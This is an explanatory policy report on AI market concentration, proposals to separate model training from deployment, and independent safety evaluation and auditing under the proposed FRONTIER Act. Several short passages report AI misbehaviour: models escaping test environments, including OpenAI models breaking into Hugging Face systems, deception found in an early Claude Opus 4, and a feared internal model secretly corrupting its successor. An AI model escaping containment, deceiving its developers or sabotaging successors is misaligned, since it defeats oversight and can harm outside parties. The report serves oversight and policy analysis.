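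Menlo Ventures estimates that revenue from AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while revenue in the rest of the market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The developers' share thus rose from just under a quarter to about 70 per cent. The reason may be better tools, lower prices, or an advantage in model access that outsiders cannot see. But independent tools as a group have not been shut out of the market, since their revenue nearly tripled.

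### The cloud companies underneath

Model developers are also customers of a more concentrated layer of the industry. They need vast numbers of chips, which they mostly rent from cloud companies that also invest in them and sell their own models. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on the main partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the FTC found that one cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve a large developer it had partnered with.

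Some see a pattern of dependence in the deals between AI developers and cloud companies. Microsoft was the only cloud provider for developing OpenAI's models for several years, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Anthropic. Owning a stake in a developer also gives a cloud company a limited reason to favour it. A cloud company with a 20 per cent stake gains only 20 cents from each extra dollar of the developer's profit, but bears the whole loss if it turns away another paying customer. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi set a demanding standard for a competitive market, requiring several rivals in every layer of the supply chain and no company operating in more than one layer. They argue that keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than reopening it later.

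On the more favourable reading, the partnerships divide labour efficiently. Cloud companies are good at raising money and running data centres, and developers are good at research. A partnership lowers the developer's cost of capital and gives both sides economies of scale. On this view, the partnerships pose little danger as long as developers can work with several competing cloud companies.

Recent events fit this reading fairly well. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, which also rents computing capacity from SpaceX. A developer with that many suppliers is hard to cut off. The start-up in the FTC's report had no such choice. The efficiency argument does little to address its problem, because giving scarce chips to the biggest partner may be efficient and still keep new developers out. If AI has a bottleneck today, it is more likely to be chips than any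 single model.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already prohibits large "gatekeeper" companies from favouring their own products, tying products together and discriminating over access to their platforms. It covers only the types of service on its list, which includes search engines, operating systems and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models. Ramzanali and Wheeler think its rules fit AI well in principle, but report that by May 2026 the European Commission had decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

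That decision leaves application developers with few protections. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching cloud providers help customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier cuts them off. European competition law applies to a refusal to supply only if the supplier is dominant, which is hard to prove when the market leader has changed within two years. Under American law, Brookings notes, even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a competitor. For now, a start-up's best protection is a contract with a long notice period and a product that works with more than one model.

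## Separating model training from deployment

A law could give start-ups more protection than a supplier's contract does, and it could take several forms already used for utilities. Neutrality is the mildest and has the most support among writers on AI. The best-developed proposal for a structural split would separate cloud computing from models and applications, so a company like OpenAI could still train a model and sell products built on it. Functional, legal and ownership separation of a model developer have no prominent advocates, and their likely effects have to be inferred from the utility rules.

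### A neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute that would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers. They modelled the main clause on the Communications Act of 1934, the law behind American telephone regulation. The ban covers prices, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to particular versions of a model. The provider's own applications and companies it has invested in count as customers.

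The draft would also bar a provider from giving its affiliates priority when computing capacity is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using an application's confidential business information to compete with that application. The provider would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. It could still charge more for faster service.

Ramzanali and Rajan say this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The clause on scarce capacity would help in such cases, because a shortage makes refusing a rival profitable and easy to excuse. But the clause covers only resources used to make a model available, so a provider could apparently still move chips from serving customers to training its next model.

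Under the exceptions, a provider need not serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on government sanctions and security lists. Another exception, for fraud, malicious activity and security incidents, is presumably meant to let providers cut off dangerous users, but as worded, it exempts them from having to protect against such activity. That mistake is easy to fix. Distillation is a harder problem, because the draft has no exception for customers who use a model's outputs to train a competitor. The provider would have to argue that such a customer is not similarly situated, or that refusing it is reasonable.

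The definitions are also so broad that a two-person company selling access to a spam filter might have to publish a service policy. A "foundation model" includes any component that uses AI and computational or statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, and there is no minimum size.

Under a neutrality rule, the developer keeps the weights and can still monitor misuse and fix faults in one place. Staged release is the practice most likely to break down. A developer that wanted to give a model with strong hacking skills to a few vetted security teams first would have to defend that choice to everyone it left out. The draft does not specify who would judge such disputes. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the FTC, the FCC or a new digital regulator, possibly alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

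### Making product teams use the public API

Functional separation would go further and apply something like Openreach's equivalence of inputs to AI. The developer's chatbot and coding teams would get each model only through the public API, on the same day and with the same rate limits as outsiders. A monitor could then compare response times for the developer's coding tool with those for rival tools.

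The weights and computing capacity would stay inside the company, but usage data would need a firewall. The model unit has to see what customers' applications are doing to detect misuse, while the product teams must not learn how a competitor's tool works. Any misuse reports that reached the product teams would therefore have to leave out commercial details.

Charging a developer's own products and its rivals the same API price would not guarantee fair competition. Suppose a heavy user's API calls cost $60 a month at list price but the developer spends only $15 to run them, and it sells its own coding tool for $40. On paper the product division loses $20, but the company as a whole earns $25. An independent tool that pays the full $60 can't match the $40 price without losing money. A regulator could require each product's price to cover its API bill, but the developer might then charge its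 own users more.

Joint development of models and products is harder to deal with. A developer can train a model on tasks inside its own coding tool, so the model learns that tool's commands. Giving rival companies the same API access does not remove this advantage. Keeping the product team out of training might make the model worse, and rivals that took part in training would have to show their tools' designs to a competitor.

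### Separate companies with one parent

Under legal unbundling, one company would train models and a sister company would deploy them. The training company would license its weights to the sister company and to outside deployers on the same terms. Each company would have its own managers, and the parent company would approve both companies' budgets.

In Höffler and Kranz's model of legal unbundling, the bottleneck needs independent managers, and in AI the bottleneck is the training company. If its managers cared only about licence income, they would have no reason to favour the sister company. Cremer and De Donder's case for legal unbundling also requires the parent to keep its influence over investment. A parent can approve a local grid's budget without deciding which retailers the grid suits. This is much harder in AI, because the choice of which model to train largely determines whom it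 will serve. A parent that sells coding tools could pay for a better coding model and neglect medical models without giving any instruction about access.

The weights could stay on the group's servers if outside deployers used them remotely, so the risk of theft need not rise much. The two companies would exchange usage data, misuse reports and patches under contracts. The group could also keep sharing chips between training and deployment, but outside deployers would want proof that they were not always last in the queue for those chips.

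### A company that only trains

Under ownership unbundling, the trainer would license its weights to other companies instead of deploying the model itself. These deployers could not share a controlling owner with the trainer, and might pay it a fixed fee plus a royalty on each use. If many deployers competed, they could add little to the price beyond their own costs.

A company that only trained models would have no chatbot of its own to protect from competitors, but it could still sell an exclusive licence to the highest bidder. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that even a structurally separated platform can choose which users to serve or charge prohibitive prices, so separating training from deployment might also require a neutrality rule.

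Much more would have to cross the boundary than under the milder designs:

| | Neutrality rule | Functional separation | Legal unbundling | Ownership unbundling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay with the provider | Stay with the model unit | Licensed, possibly without leaving the group's servers | Copied to each deployer |
| Usage data | Provider sees it but may not use it to compete | Model unit sees it, product teams do not | Shared by contract | Shared only if a licence or law requires it |
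| Misuse reports | Stay inside the provider | Pass through a firewall | Pass between sister companies | Pass between the trainer and competing deployers |
| Patches | Installed once | Installed once | Installed by the deployment company and outside hosts | Installed by every deployer |
| Computing capacity | No priority for affiliates | Same queue for everyone | Pooled within the group | Owned or rented separately |

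Misuse is harder to detect when several companies run the same model. A hacker could ask one deployer to find a weakness in some software, a second to write code that exploits it and a third to disguise the code. Each request might look harmless alone. Utility rules mostly stop information from reaching the sales business, whereas rules for an AI split would also have to require developers and deployers to share some information. The same logs can contain evidence of an attack and a customer's trade secrets, so somebody would have to separate the two quickly.

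Deployers may have too little financial incentive to install safety patches. Suppose that installing a safer version costs a deployer $1 million in testing and downtime, and prevents $3 million of expected harm to other people. The deployer has a financial reason to install it only if it would otherwise have to pay for more than a third of that harm. The licence could make patches compulsory, but as with the voltage rules for Spanish power stations, someone would have to check compliance and penalise failures.

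A split could also waste computing capacity. For example, users might need 100 chips by day and 40 by night. An integrated company with 150 chips could use the rest for training, which would leave 50 by day and 110 by night, an average of 80. If the deployer must own 100 chips and the trainer 80, the same work takes 180 chips, or 20 per cent more. This example overstates the loss if some training can't pause each morning. The two companies could avoid most of the loss by renting from the same cloud provider.

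### Separating the cloud instead

Narechania and Sitaraman propose barring companies that rent out computing capacity from also owning businesses higher in the stack, such as those that develop models or applications. They compare computing capacity to electricity, a commodity that anyone should be able to buy for any purpose. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred American railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake.

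They think such a rule is easier to enforce than neutrality, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. But Judge Greene spent years deciding what counted as "manufacturing" under the AT&T decree, and a cloud rule would raise similar questions. The rule would presumably cover SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic and trains its own models. It is less clear how the rule should treat a developer that builds data centres only for itself.

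Their proposal is fairly restrained. They would let one company keep both chips and cloud computing if regulators found the combination useful. They say structural separation could help in several parts of the industry, but they spell it out only for the cloud. For models and APIs they suggest non-discrimination rules, though they consider these second best where a company favours its own products.

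Sitaraman and Narechania also list licensing as an option in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The government could restrict entry for certain models on safety grounds, and cloud companies might have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Applications could also have to register with the model or cloud provider they use, which would help investigators trace dangerous behaviour across several companies.

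Separating the cloud would address the case in the FTC's report, in which a start-up lost priority for chips to its cloud provider's partner. It would not help a coding start-up whose model supplier sells a rival tool. It also seems to have fewer drawbacks than separating training from deployment, because a neutral cloud company could still pool demand from both and no developer would have to hand its weights to a competitor.

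### Theft and liability

Every additional copy of the weights is another chance for a thief. If each company that holds a copy has a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* companies does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each company holding a model's weights had an independent 2 per cent chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 2 per cent for the trainer alone and about 20 per cent for the trainer and ten deployers. The real figures are unknown, and a large cloud company may protect weights better than a developer can. But the loss would be permanent, and *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges that the industry's current security is probably insufficient against the most capable attackers, including governments.

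The trainer could reduce the risk by licensing only a few deployers with excellent security. These would probably be the largest cloud companies, which already dominate the layer below. A split designed to help small companies could therefore leave them dependent on a different group of large ones.

Liability creates the same pressure. A sensible rule would hold each company responsible for the harm it can best prevent. The trainer would be liable for dangerous model capabilities it failed to disclose and for weak safeguards in the weights. The deployer would be liable for poor monitoring, missing patches or further training that removed the safeguards. Many cases would involve both companies, since a criminal might exploit a flaw in the weights through an unmonitored service.

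Small deployers may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A company with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, even if it causes $500 million of harm. Compulsory insurance would help. Alternatively, victims could recover the whole amount from the trainer, which would then have good reason not to supply its model to small deployers.

Existing law is not designed for a split between training and deployment. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and reduce systemic risks, as Just Security explains. If those duties stayed with a company that only trained models, it would have to manage risks in services it could not observe. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. That approach would work well for an integrated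 developer, but after a split it would have to cover large deployers too.

### What developers learn from use

People often defend integration on the ground that use improves the product. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, examine a version of this argument. In their model, a deployer adapts a developer's model for its own product over two periods. Reaching quality Q₁ in the first period costs it

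cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

where η₁ measures how open the developer makes its model. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but it also helps a rival developer that arrives in the second period. If the deployer stays with the original developer, its cost in the second period is

cQ₂² / ((1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂))

The number k measures how much the deployer learns from use. More use in the first period therefore makes the product cheaper to improve in the second.

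A merger between developer and deployer removes the licence fee and the second markup that comes with it. But Xu and colleagues assume that the merged company never uses the newcomer's model. The merger helps only if learning is strong enough to make up for losing that option.

A numerical example shows how much depends on k. Suppose the deployer earns 5 for each unit of use before licence fees, c is 1, openness can be at most 1.5, and the licence fee is either 2.5 or 0.5. Xu and colleagues use these values in their charts. The benefit to users in each period is Q²/2, which gives the following results:

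| Arrangement | Quality, period 1 | Quality, period 2 | Total benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 3.1 | 14.1 | 104 |
| Merged, no learning (k = 0) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 39 |
| Merged, some learning (k = 0.15) | 9.2 | 14.9 | 152 |

The separate companies do equally well at both values of k, because the deployer switches to the newcomer in the second period. Users start to gain from the merger when k is about 0.11.

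This is weaker support for integrated AI companies than it may seem. The deployer's staff learn how to get good results from a particular AI model, but the developer's model itself does not improve. An independent deployer could learn the same things. The analysis also assumes that the competing AI models have the same basic quality and that there is only one deployer. If a merged company could still use a rival's model, as many coding tools do, the worst result in the table would largely disappear. A licence with a fixed fee and a low charge per use could remove the second markup without a merger.

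Xu and colleagues chose this form of learning partly because large developers' contracts exclude much business and API usage from base-model training. Ordinary conversations are also too messy to be much use in pretraining. Usage data matters more in post-training. For example, when a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested edit, the choice provides a signal about which answer was better. A company that only trained models would have to buy these signals or do without them.

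Narechania and Sitaraman suggest federated learning, in which many companies help train a common model while keeping their data on their own computers, and all of them get the improved model. This could preserve some of the benefit of integration after training and deployment are separated. However, the deployer with the best data would be helping its competitors, so it might contribute little unless the law or a payment gave it a reason to.

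### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

Independent companies already sell access to open-weight models that they host but did not train. They choose their own hardware and prices, much as they would under ownership unbundling. Open-weight models are far cheaper to use than closed ones, which suggests that competing hosts do not add a large markup.

The comparison is imperfect. A developer that gives its weights away earns no royalty from independent hosts, so low prices are weak evidence of how a company that only trained models would pay for its next one. Open-weight developers can also deploy their own models, as Moonshot does with its Kimi chatbot.

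A developer that hosts its own model can watch for hacking attempts and block accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do either for copies on other companies' servers. Moonshot therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

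That is still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. The removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. It also applies to every user, including those who need hacking skills to defend their own systems. A hosted service can give a vetted security company more help than it gives a stranger. Separation would therefore move some safety work from deployment into training, where it can survive copying but can't distinguish between users.

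Publishing a model's weights does not remove the need to monitor it during development. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the earlier Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

### When the developer is the user

Internal deployment is the hardest case for any split, because developers are among the heaviest users of their own models. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher used $2,400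 of AI a day at list prices.

None of this involves selling a model, so a rule that applies only at public release would not cover it. The draft neutrality statute probably wouldn't either, because it protects customers and a research team is not clearly a customer.

Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, points out that internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones and permission to change the company's code or execute commands. A company may also give them sensitive work, such as helping to build the next model. IAPS worries that such a model could secretly corrupt its successor.

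Outsiders can suffer too. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in-house when the models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the public and European regulators. Separating OpenAI's chatbot from its research would not have prevented this, because the models were being tested rather than sold.

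A strict split between training and deployment would have to either ban or allow trainers' internal use of their own models. Under a ban, researchers would need to buy access to their own model from a deployer. At list prices, a researcher using $2,400 of access a day would spend about $550,000 over 230 working days, though a trainer would surely negotiate a discount. The deployer would also see confidential research. Its record of how AI helps to build AI could be valuable to a regulator, but it would be another target for spies.

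If the law separated training from deployment but allowed internal use, a trainer could keep its most capable model for itself and still obey every deployment rule. The separation would then cover public chatbots but not internal use, which may matter most for safety. Writing for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argues more broadly in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses the public doesn't see.

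Regulators can oversee developers' internal use of AI models without splitting up companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reviews how existing legal frameworks apply to internal deployment and sketches a first framework for governing it. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* identifies three regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that already require plans and risk reports for internal use. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that focuses on the use of AI to develop new models. These duties would apply equally to integrated developers and companies that only train models.

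Anthropic is trying a stronger restriction on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promises that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This resembles a temporary functional separation, but between a finished model and the research team rather than between the company and its customers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on AI improving itself among Amodei's five principles for legislation, so a future law might impose something similar on competitors.

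Such a rule would need careful definitions. Fixing a bug in training software could count as capabilities research, and a safety experiment can produce a method that also makes models more capable. The wait starts after training, so it may not cover research with unfinished versions of a model. Anthropic currently decides these questions for itself.

Critics mostly object that a two-week wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible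 and seek an international agreement. The wait could still be useful if Anthropic spent it testing the new model and was prepared to extend it after a bad result.

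## Separating safety evaluation from AI developers

Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company tests its own model, judges the result and decides whether to wait longer. An independent evaluator could take over some or all of these tasks. Several such evaluators already work with AI companies, though none has a legal right of its own to stop a release.

### Who tests frontier models now

Developers' own staff do most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process. Internal teams first check whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help substantially with a biological weapon. If it has, they test whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for the company to continue training or release the model. The company pays these teams and can show them everything.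 They can recommend a delay, but managers who want to sell the model make the decision.

METR, an American non-profit, tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. Donors fund it, and it has accepted free use of AI companies' models but no payment from them for its evaluations. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered some confidential questions. Because of this access, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR has also warned the public not to assume that it officially oversees every developer and would tell the public if something alarming happened.

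Apollo Research mainly tests models for "scheming", in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. It began on philanthropic grants and has since added commercial work. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it later released, and it described Apollo's advice in its own report on the model. Apollo could not have stopped the release if Anthropic had disagreed.

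The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded government institutes that test AI models. In 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Government testers can be especially useful where the relevant knowledge is classified, since a developer may not have the data to build a good test. Neither institute can order a developer to delay a release, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has other powers over AI companies.

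### Four kinds of independence

People who call an evaluator "independent" may mean that the developer does not own it, does not pay it, cannot limit what it sees, or cannot stop it from publishing its findings or blocking a release. Few evaluators are independent in all of these ways.

| Evaluator | Ownership | Payment | Access | Power to publish or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Part of the company | Company | Broad, set by management | Neither, without management's approval |
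| METR | Separate non-profit | Mainly donors | Set by the developer, case by case | Publishes, sometimes with the developer's approval; cannot block |
| Apollo Research | Separate organisation | Grants and commercial work | Set by the developer, case by case | Some findings appear in the developer's report; cannot block |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreement | Can publish within the agreement; cannot block |
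| CAISI | Government | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreement | Can publish within the agreement; cannot block by itself |

Evaluators with more access tend to have less independence. The developer's internal team knows the most and has the least freedom, while outsiders who want to see more may have to give up some control over publication. Public funding would not solve this, because the two government institutes already have it and still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

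### What auditors can see, and how sure they can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use. When developers share more, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers of the results may therefore not know the exact test conditions, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

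Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole AI company, not just its models. Testing a model cannot show whether a spy could steal its weights, or whether managers ignore their own safety staff. Auditors would check four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would compare the company's practices with the law, the best practice elsewhere, and its own claims about each risk.

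The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, mainly about a particular system | A starting point for all frontier AI; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, fewer unverified statements, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
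| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | Research and pilot projects; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and pilot projects; not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent it uses internally. For a low level of assurance, an auditor might read the policy and try out the monitoring software. For more assurance, the auditor could compare the software's logs with staff interviews and records of computing use. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to verify that no agents were running on computers missing from those records, which nobody can yet do reliably.

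An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a finding should lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, add reviews after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

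More access also creates more opportunities for leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Evaluators can also test a model on the developer's servers without holding a copy of the weights. These measures protect files better than ideas, since an auditor who has seen a new training method will remember it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period before auditors take industry jobs, which should help protect ideas.

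The authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. All three organizations are natural candidates to carry out such audits, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the authors recommend. Their description of current practice is more convincing, partly because METR's and Apollo's staff know firsthand what developers let outsiders see.

### The case for testing in-house

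The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement. It argues mainly that internal teams know their systems and how they were built. It also reports that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Repeating every test would take a lot of time and computing power, and could reveal trade secrets. The results might still differ, because models do not always give the same answer twice.

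The Forum would use outsiders to confirm the company's own results, test the model with different methods, and supply skills the company lacks. It suggests matching the depth of their work to the risk. A model far below any danger threshold might need only a quick check, while a result close to a threshold would justify repeating the test.

Such a repeat can change whether a company adds safeguards. Suppose a company will add them if a model can complete 50 per cent of a dangerous type of task, and the model completes 48 out of 100 test tasks. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could easily be above the threshold. Testing 400 new tasks would halve that error. Unlike an outside evaluator, a company in a hurry has a reason to accept 48 per cent as a pass instead of testing further.

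The Forum's own experience also supports a larger role for outsiders. The Forum says repeat testing often uncovers subtle but important problems, including programming errors, biased scoring and models that respond very differently to small changes in wording. Competent staff can make these mistakes without trying to hide a danger.

The two sides agree that developers should keep testing their own models, but disagree about who decides when outside evaluators come in and what they see. The Forum leaves both decisions to the developer, which could then invite evaluators mainly when it expects a good result. Internal teams do know more, but that supports giving auditors access to staff and training records as much as it supports trusting the company's verdict. The shortage of testers is also partly due to limited access. METR has said that developers' willingness to share information limits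 its work more than its own capacity does.

A harder problem, for internal and external teams alike, is designing tests that reliably measure what the testers want to know. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that this is still very difficult. Making evaluators independent removes a motive to misread results, but it does not make a badly designed test informative.

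### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make outside evaluation a legal duty in the United States. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members of the House. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts them into three tiers, using their revenue and their AI development spending over the previous 36 months:

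| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None, but must publish a report on each new model it releases and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

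A company must meet both financial thresholds to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI but earned less than $50 million would avoid both outside checks, unless it had a richer affiliate. This is an odd gap, because a company that sells almost nothing may be using its most capable models internally.

The yearly audit could miss a weak safety plan, because a company that promises to run a poor test before each release and then does so has complied. The bill reduces this problem by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for the plans. It also has the licensed verifier assess more broadly whether the company's precautions are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally.

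The bill's definition of "adequate" is loose. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. On a simple calculation, a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $20 billion would pass. A verifier could not estimate either number with much confidence, so two competent verifiers might reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

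This matters because the company chooses and presumably pays its verifier. Suppose three verifiers each have an independent 70 per cent chance of spotting a serious flaw. If the government assigns one at random, the chance of missing the flaw is 30 per cent. If the company can find out in advance what each would conclude and hire the most lenient, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, because only one of the three has to miss the flaw.

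The bill partly prevents this. The verifier must send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't discard a bad one. A verifier can lose its licence if it becomes too close to the industry or if it approves a company whose precautions turn out to be inadequate. But verifiers propose their own testing methods when they apply for a licence, so a company could still pick the verifier whose methods suit it best.

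Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also let developers hire their own evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic would rule out financial ties and use a rating and assignment system to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. A regulator could also choose the evaluator without needing public money by having the company pay, as Texas does with its electricity market monitor.

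### What happens after a bad report

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would report at least every six months. A company that received criticism would have 14 days to explain its response, and the verifier would then have 7 days to judge whether that response was adequate. The company would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The bill lets a company release a model without the verifier's approval. It also does not generally require the company to follow the verifier's recommendations, though the regulations could add that requirement. The company could be fined for refusing access or failing to reply, and a verifier could report such violations to the Attorney General, but a company that replied and changed little might face only bad publicity.

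Stronger powers apply only in an emergency. If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

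There is a wide gap between ordinary criticism and an emergency. For example, a verifier might conclude that a company's protection against weight theft was too weak, even though no theft appeared imminent. That company would be much like an electricity utility that hasn't trimmed the trees near its lines. NERC, the North American grid's reliability body, can now penalise such a utility before a blackout happens, because NERC's standards set specific duties. The FRONTIER Act could work similarly if the Under Secretary wrote detailed minimum requirements, but much less well if they were vague.

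Fines could reach $1 million a day for each of most types of violation, which is less than 1 per cent of daily revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Anthropic proposes penalties linked to worldwide revenue, which would remain a deterrent as companies grew.

Licensed verifiers would themselves be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, since few organisations would assess a frontier developer if one mistake could bankrupt them. But victims of ordinary carelessness would get no compensation, so the threat of losing the licence would have to provide nearly all of a verifier's incentive to be careful.

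Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill requires companies and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not specifically require a company to record its safety decisions as it makes them. A verifier who arrives months later may therefore have to rely on people's memories.

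Verification would also take a while to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one received its licence. Even if a verifier received its licence the day the rules were issued, the hiring deadline could fall about 18 months after the Act became law. Companies will probably have replaced their current models by then.

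The bill has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists nothing after 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing AI systems. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

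The FRONTIER Act has some industry support. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. Anthropic's framework would go further in some respects, since it starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and covers a company that passes either a revenue or a spending test. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its framework. The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on auditing, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk.

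### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He also announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Embedded evaluators could follow the company's work continuously instead of arriving shortly before a release.

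Placing an evaluator inside a developer could address several weaknesses of current testing. Someone there every week can see unfinished models, internal deployment and arguments over whether to delay. It may also make better use of scarce experts. METR had earlier listed placing an employee inside a developer among the tasks that would need less of its labour than a full evaluation.

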